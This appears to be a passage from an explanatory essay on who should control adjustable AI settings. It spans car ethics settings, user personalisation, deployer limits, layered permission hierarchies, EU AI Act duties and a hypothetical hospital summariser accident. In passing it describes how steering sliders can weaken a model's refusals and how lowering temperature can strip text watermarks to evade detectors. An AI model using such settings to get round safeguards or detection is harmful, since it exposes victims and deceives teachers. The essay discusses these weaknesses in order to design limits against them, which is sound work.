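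Each person is equally likely to be in any of the three seats, so the mandatory setting cuts everyone's risk from 50 to 33 per cent. But if people can choose their own setting, each does better by choosing a selfish one. The table shows one person's risk of death under each combination of settings.

| Your car's setting | The other people choose to minimise deaths | The other people choose to protect themselves |
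| --- | --- | --- |
| Minimise deaths | 33% | 67% |
| Protect its passengers | 17% | 50% |

Whatever the others choose, protecting yourself lowers your risk by about 17 percentage points, because it saves you when you are alone in the car that makes the decision, which happens one time in six. But if everyone protects themselves, they all face a 50 per cent risk instead of 33 per cent, which makes the choice a prisoner's dilemma. Surveys from 2015 that Contissa and colleagues describe fit this pattern. Most people wanted others to have cars that minimised deaths, but preferred to ride in one that protected its passengers.

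A mandatory setting could backfire if it put people off buying safer cars. *Autonomous Vehicles*, an economics paper on moral dilemmas and the incentives to adopt self-driving cars, analyses this trade-off. Suppose human drivers cause 10 deaths per million trips, self-driving cars that minimise harm cause 5, and those that favour passengers cause 6. If 40 per cent of people would accept the first kind of self-driving car and 80 per cent the second, deaths would average 8 per million trips with the first and 6.8 with the second, so the more selfish setting would save more lives overall.

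*No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* argues that cars should have neither personal nor mandatory ethics settings. However, a car still has to do something when a crash is unavoidable, so its designers influence who is at risk even if they never intended to make an ethical choice.

#### Where the argument carries over

The argument for one mandatory setting works when a choice helps the person who makes it but harms others more, and leaves everyone worse off if everyone makes it. Many AI settings don't meet these conditions.

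| What the user changes | Who bears most of the cost | Case for a shared limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The style of a picture | The user | Very weak |
| The tone of a reply | Usually the user | Weak |
| Warmth, when asking about a child's illness | The child | Moderate |
| Temperature, when it weakens a watermark | Teachers and honest pupils | Strong |
| Steering that weakens refusals | Possible victims | Strong |

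One person's preference for brightly coloured pictures or short replies does not harm anyone else, so a mandatory style would make many users less happy and protect no one. The same is true of most choices about tone, although a warm model that agrees with a parent's mistaken diagnosis of their child could harm the child.

Watermarking comes closest to a prisoner's dilemma. If pupils could lower the temperature to weaken the watermark in AI-written text, each could gain by handing in an essay that the teacher's detector would miss. But if many did this, teachers would have less reason to trust any essay, including those pupils wrote themselves. Pupils as a group might then prefer a rule that kept everyone from changing the setting.

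Settings that weaken refusals differ from the car example because the people involved don't switch roles. Someone who uses a model to plan a fraud gains from the setting, and the victims only lose. Gogoll and Müller could appeal to every passenger's own interest, but a limit on these settings doesn't need that justification because protecting the victims is reason enough.

### Personalisation within bounds

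*Personalisation within bounds* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way to combine user choice with shared limits. National or international rules come first, and neither companies nor users can change them. Within those rules, the provider can add its own restrictions or requirements. Users can then adapt the model within both sets of limits.

Kirk and colleagues' 2024 proposal covers three kinds of personalisation. A model can adapt to a user's style preferences (such as length or formality), to their values or ideology, or to facts it has learned about them. Most settings in consumer products concern style, where wide freedom does little harm. A slider for political views would be riskier, even if each user were happy with the result. Kirk and colleagues warn that effects on individuals can add up, and that society could become more divided if many people receive answers that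 confirm their own views.

Kirk and colleagues cite Shah and Bender, who argue strongly against using language models to search for information at all. If personalised answers reinforce a user's existing beliefs, limits on the worst outputs won't prevent this, because each answer may be acceptable by itself.

The 2024 paper raises other difficulties. Personalisation takes effort, and the people the defaults serve badly may have to do the most. Software that infers preferences from conversation reduces this effort but makes it more likely that a company will profile users without their consent. Kirk and colleagues also don't assume that a personalised model will give people what they would want on reflection.

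The provider may not set the limits neutrally. A company that earns more when people spend longer with its chatbot has a reason to allow the warmest settings, and Kirk and colleagues note that providers could build a business on users' dependence. National rules could correct for this, but lawmakers would have to agree on how much warmth is too much, and the evidence so far comes from a few models and a month of use. The 2024 paper leaves open what the limits should be and who should decide them.

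The proposal has no separate level for developers or deployers, such as the maths tutor's developer and the school. They are better placed to decide when the tutor may reveal a solution. A national rule is unlikely to cover this, and the provider of the underlying model doesn't know which pupils have an exam.

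## Deployers, limits and legal responsibility

Deployers usually know more than anyone else about how people will use an output, but less than the developer about how the system produces it. A school that adopts the maths tutor, for example, knows its pupils and exam timetable but didn't build the software. Deployers also have to deal with the results.

The stakes are higher for a hospital that uses AI to summarise patient records. Its managers know which wards rely on the summaries, how rushed the doctors are and how often anyone opens the full record. Those facts determine how dangerous a missing detail is. But the hospital probably can't see the model's weights, the examples behind a steering vector or the full results of the vendor's tests. Even developers can't see everything. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, says that OpenAI may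 add messages to a conversation without the developer knowing. A deployer who buys the developer's product is even further removed from OpenAI.

The hospital should control some of the settings, because it knows its own wards. If it controlled all of them, it would have to judge changes it can't inspect.

### Ways to grant limited control

#### Capped ranges

The simplest method lets the deployer choose any value between two limits, ideally the ends of the validated range. Software can enforce these limits exactly.

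A cap is reliable only if its unit keeps the same meaning, which is a particular problem for steering because a coefficient's effect depends on the length of the vector it multiplies. Suppose the coefficient is capped at 3, the vector has length 2 and a typical activation has length 20. The largest possible push is 3 × 2/20, or 30 per cent of the activation's length. If an update brings in a vector of length 3, the same cap allows a push of 45 per cent. Capping the push as a percentage of the activation's length would keep the limit at 30 per cent.

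Like a single default, a cap also applies to every task alike.

#### Named levels

Named levels are easier to understand and quicker to test than numbers, and the provider can retune a level without asking customers to change their software. The drawback is that a level's effect can change while its name stays the same.

This happened in ChatGPT in early 2026. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, on 10 January the company reduced the thinking time for two levels of GPT-5.2 Thinking, Standard and Light, because users seemed to prefer faster replies. The update also reduced a third level, Extended, by mistake. OpenAI made another small cut to Standard on 3 February and restored Extended the next day. For 25 days, people who had chosen Extended to get more careful answers got less thinking than before, although the setting's label had not changed.

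Version numbers would help tie a setting's name to the behaviour that a hospital had checked. The hospital could keep using "Extended, version 2" while it tested version 3.

A name can also refer to a whole configuration. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* reproduces an announcement from 24 November 2026 about configurations that adapt models such as Astra and Sol to healthcare. With web search on, the adapted models can search a dedicated index of medical evidence and cite what they find. A developer building for a hospital could adopt one of these configurations without choosing any numerical settings, but would still have to test it on the hospital's own work.

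#### Identity and contracts

Another option is to give more control to customers who have identified themselves or signed a contract. *[Constructive Feedback] About Gemini 3.6 API Changes*, the open letter on Google's forum, proposes three tiers.

| Tier | Sampling settings | Safety filters | Reason given |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Free or low-volume use | A limited range, such as temperatures from 0 to 1 | Full | Google has the least basis for trusting these customers |
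| Verified or paying developers | The full range | Configurable | Billing details make them accountable |
| Enterprise customers | Full control | Custom | Legal and compliance frameworks make them accountable |

This would restore what many developers have lost, and people are less likely to misuse a service deliberately if the company knows who they are. But an identity check doesn't show whether a customer has tested a setting. The hospital would probably be in the top tier, with the most freedom, but its contract would not help it predict what a higher steering coefficient leaves out of a summary. A better condition for wider limits would be test results, which a customer could submit for the values it wants to use. The provider could then extend the range to cover those values.

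OpenAI already requires approval for access to some whole models. GPT-6 Rosalind Research, a version of GPT-6 for life sciences, requires approval for both the organisation and its users. In enterprise workspaces it is off until an administrator turns it on. OpenAI's *Changelog* describes a similar arrangement for computer security, with two levels of access for approved defenders. The Rosalind arrangement is a useful template for controlling settings because it gives the deployer's administrator a separate role. A vendor could approve a hospital for a wider range of settings, and the hospital could then decide which staff may use it.

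#### Records

A deployer can also record the settings with every output. The hospital can then find every summary affected by a bad value, though the record doesn't prevent anyone from choosing one. At 500 bytes per record, 2,000 summaries would need only about one megabyte of storage a day.

The record has to contain the value the system applied, even when the developer left the setting blank, because the default can change between models. Anthropic tells developers that a request with no instruction about thinking runs without thinking on Claude Opus 4.8 and with it on Claude Opus 5. A log containing only "thinking: not set" would not show that upgrading had turned thinking on.

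Records work after the fact, so they suit settings whose harm can be reversed. A hospital needs a limit as well as records when a doctor may act on a summary within minutes.

#### Limits on combinations

Two settings can each be acceptable alone but cause problems together. Claude Opus 5 lets developers turn thinking off at low, medium or high effort, but Anthropic blocks this at xhigh and max, where the request returns an error. Opus 4.8 allowed it at all five levels.

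A rule like this blocks the unwanted combinations and keeps every value of each setting available. Capping effort at high for everyone would have blocked the same two combinations, but also xhigh and max with thinking on.

However, someone first has to discover which combinations cause problems, and the rules become harder to follow as the number of settings grows. Four settings form six pairs, each of which could need its own rule. Errors can also appear late because Anthropic checks each request separately. A conversation with thinking off can run normally until the software raises the effort to xhigh. If a hospital's software did this only for unusually long records, a short trial might never trigger the error.

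### Layered permission

OpenAI and Anthropic already have a way to divide control between several parties, although they designed it for instructions. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions by authority. Nobody can override the root rules, which mainly prohibit serious harm. System rules, which only OpenAI can set, come next, followed by developers' instructions and then users' instructions. Guidelines rank lowest, and context alone can override them, so a user who asks for a realistic pirate, for example, doesn't also have to give permission to swear.

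OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the aim as a small set of fixed rules and a larger set of adjustable defaults. The model should usually agree to insult a user who asks for it for fun, but should refuse to help a user make a bomb.

OpenAI announced the current version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. This version reorganised the guidance around five values, including honesty and minimising harm. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, calls the hierarchy "fundamentally unchanged". However, the principle of controlling side effects moved from a root rule to a default that users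 can override.

Anthropic's constitution, which describes the character and behaviour the company wants Claude to have, ranks the parties in a similar order. Anthropic sets the outer bounds. Operators, its word for the companies and individuals that build on Claude, can adjust Claude's behaviour within those bounds, and users can adjust it further within what the operator allows. An operator can give users more freedom, but not more than the operator itself has. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with the Model Spec's rules of action, but both documents put the parties in the same order.

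Neither document has a separate layer of authority for deployers. A school has a developer's authority if it writes the tutor's standing instructions, but may have only a user's if it just buys the tutor. OpenAI gives developers wide latitude partly because it expects developers who restrict users too much to lose business. Competition protects pupils and patients less well, because they rarely choose the software.

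#### Applying the layers to numbers

Under the same scheme, each party can narrow the range it receives for a numeric setting but can't widen it. If the tutor's developer allows temperatures from 0.3 to 0.9, the school can lower the maximum to 0.5 but can't raise it to 1.

Numbers are easier to enforce than instructions. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec, so they are likely but not certain to follow a rule in the top layer. Ordinary software can check a number before the model runs, and the check gives the same result every time.

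OpenAI wants its models to follow the spirit of an instruction as well as its wording, so a model told to be brief could still give a confused pupil a full explanation. The software can't interpret a steering coefficient in this way, so a coefficient for brevity also applies to the confused pupil unless the developer has built a method that adjusts it.

Numeric limits set by different parties can also conflict, leaving no value that all of them permit. Suppose the provider releases a new model with the temperature fixed at 1. If the developer's permitted range is 0.3 to 0.9, every request fails until somebody changes the limits. A model can often find a reasonable compromise between two conflicting instructions, but for conflicting numeric limits the parties have to agree on a fallback in advance.

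The most serious difference is that a setting can change how well the model follows every layer of instructions. Li and Kasneci found that steering for a harmless purpose can weaken refusals. A user with a slider could undermine a root rule that they could never override by typing. A setting's place in the hierarchy should therefore depend on what it can affect. Users should control a tone slider only if tests show that refusals hold at both ends of its range.

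OpenAI already applies a similar principle in its own consumer products, where customisation should never override anything above the guideline level. The 2025 Model Spec also mentioned a field for numeric settings, which only OpenAI's system messages and developers' messages could include. The only setting listed was the maximum length of a reply.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act could make the limits of a documented range legally important. In the Act, unlike in the AI industry, "provider" means whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under their own name. The vendor of a hospital summariser is therefore its legal provider, even if another company trained the model.

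Most of the relevant duties cover only high-risk systems. Under Article 13, the provider must supply instructions for use that include the system's intended purpose, its tested accuracy and the known circumstances that could create risks. Article 26 requires deployers to take measures to use the system according to those instructions, to assign competent people to oversee it, and to monitor how it works. The duty to follow the instructions can apply to steering coefficients even if the Act doesn't mention them. For example, if the instructions give a range of 0 to 0.3, a hospital that chooses 0.5 isn't following them.

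#### When a deployer becomes the provider

Breaking the instructions doesn't automatically make the hospital the legal provider. Under Article 25, that happens if it makes a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system and the system remains high-risk. Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in its original conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements. The change must also affect the system's compliance with those requirements or alter its intended purpose.

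The table applies this test to a high-risk summariser with a documented range. The answers are a reading of the Act's general wording, and a regulator or court could disagree.

| What the hospital does | Follows the instructions? | Becomes the legal provider? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moves the coefficient within the range | Yes | No |
| Goes beyond the range, and the system still meets every requirement | No | Probably not |
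| Goes beyond the range, and accuracy falls below what the Act requires | No | Probably |
| Stays within the range, but uses the summaries to decide which emergency patients to treat first | No | Probably |

It is debatable whether moving a slider changes the system. A hospital could argue that using a control the vendor supplied is ordinary operation. That argument is convincing within the documented range but much weaker outside it, because the definition depends on what the provider assessed, not on whether anyone retrained the model.

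A hospital that became the legal provider would take over duties such as technical documentation and conformity assessment for a model it can't inspect. The original vendor would still have to cooperate and supply information. Most hospitals would find it far easier to ask the vendor to test a wider range of settings.

#### Dates now in force

None of the high-risk duties described above applies yet. The EU postponed them in July 2026 through a set of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in listed fields such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to systems embedded in products under EU safety law. The original general date was 2 August 2026. Some systems already on the market will have a grace period, which can end if their design changes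 significantly. This is another reason to settle whether a new setting counts as a design change.

The European Union's amending act, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the delay partly to late technical standards, which are meant to show providers how to comply. Without these standards, a vendor has little guidance on how much testing a range of coefficients needs.

All providers and deployers still have a weaker duty to take measures to support AI literacy among the staff who operate their systems. For a hospital, that could reasonably include teaching administrators what a setting does before letting them change it.

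#### Marking generated content

Article 50 imposes the duty that led Anthropic to watermark Claude's text. Systems already on the market when that duty took effect in August 2026 had until 2 December to comply, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. Deployers have separate duties, such as disclosing deepfakes.

This division leaves a gap for runtime settings. Some text watermarks depend on how the software samples tokens, so a deployer who changes the temperature might remove a mark that the law requires the provider to add. Article 25 wouldn't shift the marking duty to a school that did this with an ordinary essay-writing tool, because that article covers only high-risk systems.

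#### Official guidance

Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus* reports that the European Commission has issued draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk under Article 6 and how to meet the transparency duties in Article 50. The Article 6 guidelines should help a hospital find out whether its summariser is high-risk, and the Article 50 guidelines are relevant to watermarks. Articles 3(23) and 25 separately govern whether changing a setting is a substantial modification.

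A useful comparison is the new ban on AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent. Under the amendments, providers should anticipate foreseeable misuse, including ways around their safeguards that need no significant technical modification. A company that controls access to its system through a website may have to do more than one that releases an open model. Deployers break the ban only if they use a system for the purpose of making such images, not if it generates them by accident. If regulators treated settings the same way, a vendor would have to expect that somebody will push an unlocked slider to its end. But this reasoning applies only to the ban, and a deployer such as a hospital can harm a patient without intending to.

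### A hospital goes beyond the range

Suppose a vendor runs an open-weight model that summarises patient records, and steers it towards brevity. The steering coefficient is expressed as a fraction of the typical activation length, and the vendor's instructions give a tested range of 0 to 0.3. Doctors complain that the summaries are too long, so a hospital administrator sets the coefficient to 0.5. The summaries get shorter, but a few weeks later one of them omits a penicillin allergy. A doctor prescribes penicillin and the patient has a severe reaction.

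The administrator had checked 50 summaries at the new value and found nothing wrong. But if one summary in 100 now had a serious omission, there would still be a 61 per cent chance of finding none in a sample of 50.

#### Is the system high-risk?

Whether a medical summariser is high-risk depends largely on what the vendor sells it for. The amended Act narrows the term "safety component" to exclude systems intended solely for purposes such as user assistance, efficiency or convenience, and a system doesn't qualify merely by being part of a regulated product. A tool that only saves doctors reading time may therefore not be high-risk. But software intended to guide diagnosis or treatment can be a medical device in its own right, and many such devices would be high-risk under the Act. Two summarisers built on the same model could be in different categories because their vendors describe different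 purposes.

If this system is high-risk and the accident happens after August 2028, the hospital has failed to follow the instructions and may have become the legal provider. If the accident happens today, or the system isn't high-risk, those articles don't apply, but the hospital could still be liable under its contract with the vendor and under medical negligence law. In either case, the AI Act doesn't determine who compensates the patient.

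#### Who is responsible?

On these facts, the hospital bears most of the responsibility. It chose a value outside the range and was best placed to know that doctors were prescribing from the summaries. The vendor's share depends on how it designed the control. If the slider ran to 1 with no warning, and the limit of 0.3 appeared only deep in a manual, the vendor made an obvious mistake easy. It could easily have added a hard cap or required a second person's approval for anything above 0.3.

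The company that trained the open-weight model has the weakest connection to the accident, since it chose neither the vector nor the coefficient. The doctor's responsibility depends on whether hospital policy required the doctor to look at the full record and whether there was realistically time to do so.

Different evidence could change these conclusions.

| What the records show | Effect on responsibility |
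| --- | --- |
| The administrator dismissed a warning that 0.5 was untested | More falls on the hospital |
| The vendor had told the hospital by email that 0.5 was safe | Much of it moves to the vendor |
| The setting stayed at 0.3, but an update made the vector longer | Most of it moves to the vendor |
| The allergy was missing from the patient's record | The setting didn't cause the omission |

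#### What the record needs to contain

Most of these questions could be answered from two logs. A change log would record who raised the coefficient, when, why and with whose approval, along with the documented range and any warning on the screen at the time. An output log would link each summary to the version of the patient record it was based on, the exact model and steering vector, the layer, the coefficient the software applied and the other settings. It should also record whether the doctor opened the full patient record.

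With those details, an investigator could test whether the setting mattered, provided the vendor has kept the old model and vector. Suppose the vendor generates 200 summaries of the same patient record at each value, and the allergy is missing from 10 at a coefficient of 0.3 and 80 at 0.5. About 70 of the 80 omissions are then due to the higher value, so there is roughly an 88 per cent chance that it caused the omission under investigation. If 60 were missing at 0.3, the chance would be only 25 per cent, and the vendor's tested range would look unsafe.

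The AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk systems. Article 12 requires them to be able to log events that help identify a substantial modification, which should include moving a coefficient out of its range. Deployers will have to keep any automatic logs they control for at least six months. Six months is short for a hospital, because a patient may not learn for years that a summary left something out. Hospitals could avoid this problem by keeping the settings for as long as the medical record.
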